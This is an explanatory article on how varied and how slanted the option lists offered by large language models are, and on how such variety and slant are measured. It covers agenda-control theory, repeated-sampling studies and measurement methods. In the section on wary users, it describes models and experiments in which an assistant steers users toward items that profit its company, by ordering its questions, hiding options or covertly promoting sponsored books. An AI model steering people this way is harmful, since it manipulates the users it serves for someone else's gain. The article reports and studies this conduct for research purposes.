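# Diversity and slant of options generated by large language models

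## Why it matters which options a language model offers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text in reply to written requests. People ask these chatbots for facts and finished prose, and also for options to choose from, such as names for a product, careers to consider, or policies to put before a council. They may then pick one option from the list, combine several, or reject them all. Researchers in computer science, psychology, economics and political science now study these lists. They measure how much the options differ and whether they favor one direction, and they test whether people who see a list decide differently from people who do not.

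A city official might ask a chatbot for five ways to cut traffic downtown. The chatbot could suggest retimed signals on the main street, sensors at the junctions, a control room for the lights, a "green wave" for commuters and software that predicts queues. All five are ways to manage the traffic lights better. It could instead suggest a congestion charge, higher parking fees, a local fuel levy, a bridge toll and a ban on cars in the old town. These are five different measures, but they all make driving more expensive or harder, and none makes another way of traveling easier. Even a varied and balanced list can lack the measure that would suit the city best, such as a bus lane on a road where buses sit in the same queue as cars. An official who had never thought of a bus lane would not notice that it was missing.

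An *option set* is the ideas, alternatives or recommendations that a model returns in response to one request. Option sets have a *slant* if they systematically depart from a stated reference in one direction. A single list of five restrictions on drivers could be an accident, so detecting slant requires many lists. The reference might be what transport planners propose when asked the same question, what cities have adopted, or what political parties want. The five restrictions might look lopsided compared with what a typical American city has adopted, but ordinary compared with a green party's program.

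An *agenda effect* is a change in what someone decides caused by which options they saw, whether or not anyone intended it. If the official retimes the signals but would have chosen the bus lane had it been on the list, the list had an agenda effect. If the official would have retimed the signals anyway, the list had no agenda effect, even if it was slanted.

Variety and slant are largely independent. Ten proposals on housing might include rent caps, public construction, a tax on empty homes and seven other very different measures, all from the left. That set is varied but slanted. One centrist proposal reworded ten times has no variety, and no slant relative to a centrist reference. At the extremes, slant does limit variety, because ten proposals at the far left end of a scale cannot differ in their position on it, though they can still differ in what they would do. A user who senses that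 a list is narrow and asks for "ten more, all different" may get real variety with the same slant.

### Keeping things off the table

Political scientists worried about who chooses the options long before chatbots existed. They use the term *agenda control* for influence over a decision that comes from choosing which options reach the decision-maker.

Around 1960, American scholars disagreed about who ran the country's towns. Sociologists repeatedly found that a few people held power, while political scientists of the "pluralist" school found that it was widely spread. The pluralists studied concrete decisions, looking at who made a proposal, who vetoed it and who won. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) objected that this method can detect power only in disputes that come up for decision. People can also use power to uphold values and procedures that keep an issue from coming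 up, and when they do this most successfully, there is no decision to study. One of their examples was a citizens' commission in New Haven that had never vetoed anything the mayor proposed. Robert Dahl, who had studied the city, took this as evidence that the commission had little power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the same record would also fit a commission so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike.

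A year later, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) gave the name "nondecision-making" to the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues. Anyone who studies chatbots faces the same problem as in New Haven, because a log of what users picked from their lists omits the options that never appeared. Studying slant therefore requires a reference from outside the lists.

Bachrach and Baratz did not think an omission had to be intended. They accepted that people can dominate others without knowing it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged them. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, considered this a basic confusion in the concept, since "nondecision" covered both covert control by somebody and a general bias in how a community works. The criticism is fair, and the two terms above separate these cases. A company that instructs its chatbot to leave out a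 competitor's product exercises agenda control. A model that seldom lists bus lanes because few of its training texts mention them may well have an agenda effect, even though nobody is exercising control.

A list can also omit options because of how it defines the problem. According to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), AI systems in schools, hospitals and welfare agencies help to define what a decision is about before anyone makes it, by representing need as a predicted cost and merit as a score. The same thing happens, in a mild form, with the official's request. A list of five ways to move cars faster through downtown treats traffic as a problem of flow, so a measure that reduces the number of trips hardly counts as an answer.

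### The setter model

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) uses a model of local budget votes to show how much someone can gain merely by choosing what to propose. An official, the "setter", proposes a level of spending, which voters can accept or reject but not amend. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level that the law prescribes, the status quo. The setter knows what the voters want and would like the largest budget that can pass.

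In an invented example, a voter's ideal budget is 50 and the status quo is 20. The voter accepts any proposal at least as close to 50 as the status quo is, which means anything from 20 to 80. A setter who wants 100 therefore proposes 80, and it passes. The voter ends up as far from the ideal as before, so the setter gets the whole benefit of the change. If 50 had also been an option, it would have won. The setter got this result by leaving out 50, without having to lie about the budget or change the voter's mind.

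If the voter's ideal budget is *m* and the status quo *q* is lower, the highest budget that can pass is 2*m* − *q*. With an ideal of 50, the setter can get at most 60 when the status quo is 40, and the full 100 when it is 0. If the status quo is 50 or above, the setter can't get any increase approved. Romer and Rosenthal proved more generally that, for a whole electorate, lowering a status quo that is already below the median voter's ideal never reduces the budget the setter can get approved, and may raise it.

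Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that must demolish an old bridge to replace it. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the new one that voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a new one so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one. In their typical case, the setter is a school superintendent who may sincerely believe that the schools need the money.

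When a language model gives advice, the status quo is whatever the user would do without its list of options. An official with a decent plan of her own loses little by rejecting a mediocre list, but one who has no plan and a council meeting the next morning has little choice but to pick from it.

Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics, and its assumptions (one proposer, one vote, no amendments) rarely all hold. But some of the proposer's power survives when they are relaxed. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a flying club's vote on which aircraft to own. Its authors, club members with a chance to shape the agenda, faced a few hundred possible fleets, strong disagreements and a single meeting. They concluded that within a certain range of circumstances, whose limits they had not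 yet found, control of the agenda alone is enough to control a group's decision.

### What a wary user can do

Unlike the voter in the setter model, a chatbot user can ask again, consult another source, add an option of her own, or discount the list because she distrusts whoever is behind it. In the budget example, she could undo the setter's advantage just by asking "what about 50?"

Research on voting supports, with reservations, the general point that suspicion weakens an agenda setter. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) summarizes earlier theory, in which a setter is close to a dictator when everyone votes sincerely and much weaker when everyone votes strategically. It then shows that setters regain some influence over strategic voters when the theory includes the kinds of agenda that legislatures really use. More rounds of voting do not always help the voters. *Who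 Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who can make repeated proposals, fitting each one to the result of the last vote. Under a condition that holds in many settings, she gets her favorite outcome wherever the process began, even against sophisticated voters. That result concerns a legislature, where different majorities can approve different steps. A chatbot with a single user has no shifting majorities to exploit, so the result does not show that asking it again is useless.

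The closest analysis of chatbots themselves is *Controlling the Conversation* (2026) by Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, who did much of the work while all three were at Google Research. It presents a mathematical model of an assistant that helps a user search among a number of items. The company behind the assistant knows what each item is worth to the company but not to the user, and the user does not know the items at first. The assistant asks questions that divide the items into groups ("casual or fine dining?"). After each question, the user gets a sense of the average quality of each group and picks the better one, until one item remains.

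Suppose three restaurants are worth 6, 10 and 1 to a user, and the company behind the assistant earns most from the one worth 6. The assistant asks whether she wants that one or something else. The other two average 5.5, so she takes the one worth 6 and never learns about the one worth 10. If the assistant had offered the restaurant worth 10 first, she would have taken it. All three restaurants were available throughout, and the order of the questions decided the outcome. Banchio and colleagues also proved that an assistant that cannot hide items can never bring the user to one worth less to her than the average of them all, so it could not steer her to the restaurant worth 1.

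Because the company does not know the user's tastes, any fixed order of suggestions works very badly for the company with some users. The best policy in the model is to suggest single items in a partly random order, which guarantees the company at least 1/(*n* − 1) of what it could earn if it knew the user's tastes, where *n* is the number of items. In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares the fixed order to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first, and draws the lesson for public policy that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile. However, the guarantee in the model protects the company's earnings, and in the worst cases used in the proof, the company does badly because the user gets the item she likes best. Where the two sides' interests conflict, the user may have good reason to want a predictable assistant.

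The findings on hidden items are the most relevant to option sets. If users take the list at face value and have no alternative, the company does best by showing only its own favorite. If users have an alternative whose value the company doesn't know, it does best by giving every item some chance of appearing, because each omission risks driving some users away. Hiding items also doesn't benefit the company if users can tell how good the hidden items are on average and leave when that average is better than everything shown. In this model, then, the freedom to leave protects users against omission but not against the order of the questions, which still steers them when nothing is hidden.

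All of this is theory, and it assumes users who are better informed than many real ones. People will discount a list only if they suspect it is slanted. In two experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), most participants did not notice that a chatbot was steering them toward sponsored books. A trustworthy third party can help when the adviser's motives are unclear, and Lupia (1992) included credible endorsements in a model of referendums in which voters are unsure what the agenda setter wants.

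In the setter model, 50 would have won if it had been on the list, but including the best option is not always enough. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models shoppers who give too much weight to whichever feature stands out, price or quality. Without an assistant, some of them compare a premium product with a basic one and buy the premium one. An honest assistant instead shows them the two products that are best for them, the premium one and a middling one. Next to the middling product, the premium one looks expensive for what it adds, even though its price has fallen, so some shoppers switch and lose more in quality than they save. The assistant ranks every product correctly, but showing the premium product beside the middling one causes the harm. A check for missing good options would not catch this.

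### How a model produces a list

A language model generates its options one token at a time rather than retrieving them from a stored list. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called *sampling*. The model then computes new probabilities based on all the text so far, and the software draws again.

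A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, an entry in the traffic list has an 80% chance of beginning with "signal" and a 20% chance of beginning with "bus". At 0.5, the chances become about 94% and 6%, and at 2, about 67% and 33%. Close to zero, the entry almost always begins with "signal".

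Each entry in a list depends on the entries before it, so a model can avoid repeating itself within the list. Separate conversations normally have no such link. If officials in two cities send the same request for five ideas, the model starts from the same probabilities each time, and the officials may unknowingly receive much the same list. A higher temperature makes this overlap less likely, but it does not necessarily reduce slant. If the likely and unlikely options all lean the same way, choosing the unlikely ones more often does not change the lean.

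The probabilities come from training, which usually has several stages. Developers first train a *base model* only to predict the next token in a huge quantity of text. A base model that receives the official's question may continue with four more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains the model on example answers, which teaches it to respond to a request. In *preference optimization*, people or other models compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate higher.

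Any of these stages could change which traffic measures the model suggests. The texts used to train the base model may mention traffic signals far more often than bus lanes. The writers of the example answers may have favored short lists of familiar measures, and raters may have marked down answers that proposed a congestion charge because they dislike paying one. The writers and raters could have done this without thinking about the options a city official would later choose from.

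## How variety and slant are measured

Suppose 100 city officials each ask a chatbot for one way to cut downtown traffic. Eighty are advised to retime the signals, ten to install sensors at the junctions, five to introduce a congestion charge and five to add a bus lane. Some measures of variety count the ideas in these answers, while others compare the texts, and the two kinds can give different results.

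### Counting ideas

The simplest measure is the number of different ideas, which here is four. Counting them requires deciding which answers express the same idea. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a test of how varied models' answers are, counts two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one.

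The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100, where it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. Their program compares each answer in turn with a random member of each existing group. The answer joins the first group whose member the classifier judges equivalent, or starts a new group if there is no match. The score, distinct-*k*, is the number of groups after *k* answers. The count for any single request is rough because the classifier disagreed with the human labels on about one pair in five.

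A count also depends on how many answers the researcher collects. Ten answers drawn with the officials' probabilities would contain about 2.5 different ideas on average, so counts are comparable only when the samples are the same size. And a count gives the bus lane, with five answers, the same weight as retimed signals, with eighty.

The *effective number of options* corrects for this. It is the number of equally common options that would give the same spread as the one observed:

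effective number = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of answers that express a given idea, and the sum runs over all the ideas. For shares of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the terms −*p* ln *p* are about 0.179, 0.230, 0.150 and 0.150, which add up to 0.708. The effective number of ideas is exp(0.708), or about 2.0. If each of the four ideas had a share of 0.25, the sum would be ln 4 and the effective number would be exactly 4.

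An effective number of 2 can come from two equally common ideas, or from one dominant idea and a few rare ones, as with the officials. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore interpret it alongside the share of the most common idea. They also warn that there is no set rule for how finely to divide the ideas. The officials' effective number falls to about 1.5 if signals and sensors count as one idea, "better traffic lights", and rises to about 3.5 if the eighty signal answers are split equally into two kinds of retiming.

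Measured variety also depends on what counts as one answer. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and some replies contained several. The effective number was 6.2 when every metaphor in every reply was counted, and 1.9 when only replies with a single metaphor were kept.

Researchers can sort ideas along several dimensions instead of giving each idea one label. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, labeled ideas for fitness products by industry context (9 categories), psychological need (9) and product form (10). They then counted how many of the 28 categories and 810 possible combinations the ideas used, and calculated the average number of dimensions on which two ideas differed. This method shows where ideas vary, but it doesn't measure differences outside the chosen dimensions.

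None of these counts measures the quality of the ideas, so a model could score well by adding absurd ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a "utility" score. A repeated idea gets zero points, a new one gets points for quality, and each answer counts 0.8 times as much as the one before it, because a user may stop reading.

### Comparing texts

Labeling thousands of answers is slow, so many studies compare texts automatically. A program turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. *Embedding similarity* is usually the cosine of the angle between two such lists. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. The usual summary of *n* answers is the mean over all pairs:

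mean pairwise similarity = 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ cos(*i*, *j*), with each pair counted once

A set of answers can have a low mean pairwise similarity even if it contains many duplicates. Suppose ten answers consist of five unrelated ideas, each stated twice in identical words. Of the 45 possible pairings, 40 have a similarity of 0 and five have a similarity of 1, so the mean is only 0.11 and the set looks varied. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) also reports the average distance from each answer to its nearest neighbor, which would be zero in this case.

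More seriously, embedding similarity depends on wording as well as ideas. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because they phrased it differently. A model's proposals for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. People vary their wording more than models do, so embeddings can exaggerate how much more varied people's ideas are. In the same study, the gap between people and a model was roughly two to three times as large with an embedding measure as with categories, though both measures ranked the conditions in the same order.

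*StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested embeddings against the judgment of 12 people with engineering experience. Participants saw an idea, such as a measuring cup for the blind, and chose which of two variants was more like it. Embeddings of the whole text agreed with the majority in only 51% to 52% of cases. A method that first uses a language model to split each idea into purpose, mechanism and implementation agreed in 87%. The researchers built the variants around much the same distinctions, which probably favored their method.

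The embeddings' agreement varied widely with what the variants changed, so the 51% to 52% is also not the result of uniform guessing. Agreement was 94% when one variant kept the core mechanism, the other changed it, and both changed the implementation. It fell to 3% when both variants kept the mechanism and only one kept the implementation. Guessing would do much better than 3%, so something in how a model had written the variants may have misled the embeddings. The 94% is encouraging for option sets, since options such as a bus lane and a retimed signal differ in mechanism.

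Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether cosine similarity separates pairs of answers with the same idea from pairs with different ideas, using models' answers to 15 prompts. The same-idea pair scored higher than the different-idea pair about 73% of the time. Answers to the same prompt often scored around 0.7 even when their ideas differed, which is why a fixed threshold for "the same" is in dispute. Measures of ideas and measures of text are therefore related but not interchangeable. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found a correlation of −0.44 between the entropy of idea classes and average cosine similarity for GPT-4o on one set of problems, where −1 would have been a perfect match.

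*Rao's quadratic entropy*, which comes from ecology, combines how common the ideas are with how different they are:

*Q* = Σ Σ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the difference between ideas *i* and *j*, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. *Q* is the average difference between two answers drawn at random, where the same answer may be drawn twice. If the officials' four ideas are all completely different, *Q* is 0.345, compared with 0.75 if the answers were split evenly among them. If the difference between signals and sensors is only 0.2, because both are ways to manage traffic lights, *Q* drops to about 0.22.

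*Q* is only as accurate as the differences used to calculate it. Many researchers use 1 minus the cosine similarity, which makes *Q* equal to (1 − mean pairwise similarity) × (*n* − 1)/*n*. *Q* is then as sensitive to wording as mean pairwise similarity is.

*Q* can separate two kinds of sameness: *within-model repetition*, where one model gives similar answers when asked the same thing many times, and *cross-model convergence*, where different models give similar answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues show that when each model contributes the same number of answers, the pooled *Q* equals the average *Q* within models plus a part due to differences between models. For example, if one model always proposes signals and another always proposes a bus lane, each has a *Q* of zero, but their pooled answers have a *Q* of 0.5, all of it from the difference between the models.

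### Measuring slant

A varied set can still be slanted, so slant needs its own measures.

The most direct measure is the *inclusion rate*, the share of option sets in which a given kind of option appears. If 30 of 200 lists contain a bus lane, its inclusion rate is 15%. The rate is the same whether the bus lane is listed first or twentieth, so researchers can also report its average rank in the lists that include it. Average rank can mislead by itself, because an option that appears in only two lists but ranks first in both has a perfect average.

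For political slant, a person or a model can label each proposal as left, center or right. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, asked each model for 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 American topics and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, label them. He scored left as −1, center as 0 and right as +1, and took the average:

score = (number of right − number of left) / total number

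Ten proposals, with six from the left, three from the center and one from the right, score (1 − 6)/10 = −0.5. A legislature whose members divide 4/3/3 in the same order scores −0.1, and an even split scores 0. The proposals therefore score 0.4 lower than the legislature and 0.5 lower than an even split.

Different mixes of proposals can have the same average score. Ten centrist proposals average 0, and so does a set of five left-wing and five right-wing ones. It is therefore better to report the shares of left-wing, centrist and right-wing proposals along with the average. The scale also doesn't measure how far left or right a proposal is, so a modest rise in child benefits and the nationalization of every bank count as equally left-wing.

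About one in eleven lists of ten proposals drawn independently from the legislature's 4/3/3 mix would score −0.5 or lower by chance, so a single list is weak evidence of slant.

Another approach compares vocabulary. From remarks in the US Congress between 2010 and 2022, Rozado selected 2,000 two-word phrases that one party used far more than the other, half of them Democratic ("gun violence") and half Republican ("balanced budget"). He then calculated how far a model's use of these phrases was from each party's, with a measure called the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. For two distributions *P* and *R*, with *M* as their average, it is

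JSD(*P*, *R*) = ½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *R* ln(*R*/*M*)

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The slant score is the divergence from the Democrats minus the divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means the text is closer to the Democrats.

Suppose the only two phrases counted are "gun violence" and "balanced budget", and "gun violence" makes up 80% of the Democrats' uses, 20% of the Republicans' and 60% of the model's. The model's divergence is about 0.024 from the Democrats and 0.086 from the Republicans, so its score is 0.024 − 0.086 = −0.062.

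Rozado tested the method on a million articles from 48 news outlets. Its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' political leanings by AllSides, a company that rates media bias. The method therefore works well for news articles, but a model's text may differ from them. Rozado notes that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday language than Republican ones such as "fiscal year", in which case plain language would look Democratic. The method also measures a text's wording, which may not match what the text proposes, since an argument against gun control may well mention gun violence.

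### Measuring what is missing

Inclusion rates follow one kind of option at a time. But a user who needs one good option may not care which one it is. *Coverage* measures whether any good option appears among the first *K* that the model offers:

coverage at *K* = requests with at least one good option in the first *K* / all requests

Suppose ten cities ask a chatbot for transport ideas, and planners have listed good measures for each city. The chatbot's first five ideas include a listed measure in four cities, and its first ten do in seven. Coverage is therefore 40% at five ideas and 70% at ten, so the omission rate falls from 60% to 30%. Coverage cannot fall as *K*, the number of ideas counted, increases, so a coverage figure means little unless the study also reports *K*.

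In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) measured coverage using products that people had named in online replies to the same requests. For each request, they asked a model for three lists of 20 products, merged them, and checked the first 10 and the first 40 names. Few shoppers would request and merge three lists, so coverage at 40 is closer to what the model can produce than to what a typical user sees. Coverage varied widely between kinds of product. The researchers separately measured selection, which is how often the model chose a product that people had named when its own list contained one. A model can fail at either step, so coverage alone does not show whether the final advice is good.

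The list of "good" products was not exhaustive, so a sensible suggestion that nobody had made online counted as a miss. The program that compiled the list could also include products that a commenter had mentioned only to criticize.

Coverage can also measure how much of the range of human ideas a model produces. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, count a human answer as covered if at least one model answer is close enough to it in embedding space. In their illustration, four people suggest uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. The model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using it as a lash. It covers three of the four human answers, and two of its own three answers fall within the human range.

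When the researchers compared two groups of people of the same size, the second group covered only about 89% of the first group's answers, so 100% would be the wrong target for a model. The results also depend heavily on how similar two answers must be to count as a match. On a task about unusual uses for objects, the models' average coverage, as a share of the second group's, ranged from 21% with a strict definition to 60% with a loose one. It stayed below the human level under every definition tested, so the existence of the gap is more certain than its size.

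### Choosing a reference distribution

A low effective number does not prove that a model is too narrow. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people asked to complete the phrase "as busy as a" would also repeat one another. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) make a similar point about opinions in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, noting that a concentrated set of answers may represent a population well if its members largely agree. Researchers therefore need a *reference distribution*, a mix of options to compare with the model's, to judge variety as well as slant, and every choice of reference has its own problems.

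When human answers serve as the baseline for a creative task, the result depends on who gives them. Zhang and colleagues wrote eight answers per prompt themselves and, because they all worked or studied at one institution, treated the result as an approximate lower bound on human variety. People recruited online may get their answers from a chatbot. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample online, suspected that models had written most of it, and did not use it as a baseline. Deng and colleagues recruited 121 people and excluded those who spent more than 10% of the session on other screens, which left 99, though this check would not catch someone using a chatbot on a phone.

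Official records, such as the traffic measures that cities have adopted, are harder to contaminate. But they include only options that survived earlier decisions, the same gap that Bachrach and Baratz found in the study of local power. If no city council ever allowed a vote on a congestion charge, a chatbot that never mentions one will still match the record. Records also go out of date. The main product requests that Hallak and colleagues used are from 2019, and a newer model may recommend something that did not exist then.

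Party positions are a suitable standard for measuring slant on political questions, but they vary by place and change over time. Rozado cautions that his largely American results may not apply elsewhere. If an election changed the legislature from 4/3/3 to 3/3/4, the ten proposals in the example would seem more slanted even though the model had not changed. If the parties agree to ignore an option, the measure also does not count its absence from a chatbot's list as slant.

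Expert opinion is most useful when some options work better than others. If transport planners agree that sensors rarely help, a list is better without them. But the choice of experts can introduce a slant, since traffic engineers may favor signals and public transport planners may favor buses. In *StructSim*, the engineers agreed closely on which ideas were new, but agreement within one profession does not show that people outside it would agree.

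The reference score from an even split depends on the choice of labels, although an even split looks neutral and requires no data. With the labels left, center and right, the score is 0. Dividing the left into "left" and "far left" puts half of all proposals on the left and changes the score to −0.25. An even split also gives equal weight to proposals that nobody supports and proposals that most people want.

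The same ten proposals, with a score of −0.5, therefore depart from these references by different amounts:

| Reference | Mix (left/center/right) | Reference score | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | 40% / 30% / 30% | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Legislature after the election | 30% / 30% / 40% | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Even split over three labels | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0 | −0.5 |
| Even split over four labels, two of them left | 50% / 25% / 25% | −0.25 | −0.25 |

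All four departures are to the left, so the choice of reference changes their size but not their direction. The direction would depend on the reference for a set that scored −0.05, which would be to the right of the first legislature and to the left of the second.

Even a model that perfectly matches a reference population overall can be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, one that favors an option by 80% to 20% and one that opposes it by the same margin. A model that reverses the two groups' views still matches the population as a whole, which is evenly split. If the groups were drivers and bus passengers, the model's advice tailored to either group would be wrong, but the overall comparison would show no slant.

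### Errors from prompts and judges

Small changes in a request can change the measured slant. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' apparent political views changed greatly with the wording of the prompt, or when open questions replaced multiple-choice ones. Requiring a model to choose an answer can exaggerate a preference. If a model has a 60% chance of giving a left-wing answer and a 40% chance of giving a right-wing one, and the researcher records only the most likely answer, the model will look left-wing every time. Forced choices can also hide a preference. In Rozado's study, base models scored close to the center on multiple-choice political tests but slightly left on his other measures, possibly because their often incoherent answers added noise.

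Different measures can also respond differently to the same change in a prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, Rao's *Q* for the pooled answers, which is computed from embeddings, rose by about 30%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. However, this count may have missed some new ideas, because the new prompt also produced many more answers that the labeling model could not place in any recurring idea.

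The labeler in that experiment was itself a language model, as in many of these studies. Models are fast and cheap judges, but their errors can be mistaken for findings. Suppose a judge mislabels one centrist proposal in five as left. Over many lists with the 6/3/1 mix, the average score moves from −0.5 to −0.56. If the researcher takes the legislature's score from its members' party labels, the departure grows from −0.4 to −0.46 entirely because of the judge's errors. If the same judge also labels the legislature's own proposals, that score moves from −0.1 to −0.16 and the departure returns to −0.4. The errors cancel here because both mixes contain the same share of centrist proposals. They would not cancel if the judge treated text by models differently from text by people, and Schaeffer and colleagues cite evidence that judges favor text resembling their own.

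The order of the options can also affect judges' decisions. Hallak and colleagues asked models to compare their own car recommendation with one from an online reply, then repeated the question with the order reversed. In about a quarter of the trials, the small model Llama-8B chose whichever car came first both times. Asking in both orders exposes this error but doubles the number of queries.

The instructions given to a judge also determine what it measures. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a benchmark that groups people's opinions into clusters and calculates what share of the clusters a model's answer represents. Under the original instructions, the judge decided whether the whole answer read like something a given person would say, which favored one-sided answers. The researchers instead had the judge decide whether the answer contained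 at least one perspective that matched that person's view. The new instructions suit a measure of coverage better, but they also favor the kind of answer the researchers had trained some of their own models to give.

Asking a judge for something that people can check is safer. Anyone can look in the text to check an answer to "What does this text compare time to?", but not an answer to "How similar are these two texts, from 1 to 10?" Schaeffer and colleagues asked the first kind of question and had a separate model instance relabel 100 answers from each of two collections without seeing the original labels. When synonyms counted as matches, the new main label was among the original ones for all 100 answers in one collection and 96 in the other. The labels were therefore consistent, but a model assigned them both times, so the check could not reveal a mistake that both instances shared.

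## Repeated sampling: how often models give the same ideas

When a hundred city officials send a chatbot the same request, each sees only one answer and cannot tell how much it resembles the others. A researcher can find out by sending the request a hundred times. This method, called *repeated sampling*, shows how often a model repeats its own ideas (within-model repetition) and, if the researcher uses several models, how similar their ideas are (cross-model convergence).

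### Fifty answers to each of a hundred requests

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, applied the method to real user requests. They took 37,426 short messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used GPT-4o to select the 26,070 that had more than one good answer. About 15% of these asked for brainstorming or ideas. For the main experiment they chose 100 of the 26,070, including a request for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

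The researchers tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. They sent each request to each model 50 times, at a temperature of 1, and the software drew each token from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. The mean pairwise similarity of the 50 answers was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which come from companies in different countries.

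Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both of these models wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models from Alibaba gave the same nine-word motto for the social media page.

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of answers to different requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that any sensible writer's answers to the same request would score higher than this, because they share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a format. They proposed a stricter comparison, with the similarity of answers to the same request that express different ideas.

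The researchers used answers from 43 models, shared by Jiang's team, to look for pairs that scored as similar but expressed different ideas. A language model labeled the idea in each answer to 15 requests, and a program grouped the answers to 50 requests by their embeddings. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 when sorted by label and 0.72 when sorted by embedding group, and 20% and 32% of them, respectively, passed the 0.8 threshold. Two answers may therefore score above 0.8 even though one compares time to a river and the other to a thief.

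This weakens the cross-model result in particular, since the bottom of its range, 0.71, is about what two different ideas score. But much repetition remains, as Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for different ideas. The stricter comparison also has a weakness, because it uses only text by models. If models share a style that makes even their different ideas sound alike, that style raises the baseline. Comparing against human answers to the same requests would measure this effect, but neither team has a usable set of them.

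Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each request and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, these 50 came from about eight models. They would all come from one model if each model had ideas entirely its own, and from about 22, by Schaeffer and colleagues' estimate, if the models were interchangeable. Nobody has measured the same thing for 25 independent human writers, so it is hard to say whether eight is a lot.

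### The river of time

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted embeddings of the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and originally wrote that the answers formed "just two primary clusters", one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 more recent models and had a language model note what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Some answers contained several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Many other comparisons were rarer, including 23 that appeared in fewer than seven answers each. In the original answers from 43 models, a river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%. The answers thus had one dominant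 idea and many rare ones, with no second cluster. The map was misleading because two dimensions capture only part of the variation in embeddings, between 25% and 41% in the new data.

Users get less choice from the long tail of comparisons than its length suggests. Of the 37 comparisons in the new answers, 26 appeared only in replies that listed several metaphors, and most of those replies came from five of the 15 models. Among the 617 replies with a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river. If two people each received one of these replies at random, both would get a river about 72% of the time.

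Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues chose in advance, which included love, silence and food. People may be repetitive about time too, since the comparison with a river goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. A model that always answers "river" could be faithfully reproducing a human habit.

Jiang and colleagues have since softened their wording. They now describe "two visually prominent regions" on the map and add that the similarity of unrelated answers is not a matched baseline. They had concluded that the solution must come from changes in training, but now call training "another crucial component" alongside changes made when the model is used.

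The two teams disagree more about how to describe and explain the repetition than about whether it exists. Schaeffer and colleagues tested newer models with other requests and measured an average within-model similarity of 0.805, close to the original result.

### Models compared with people

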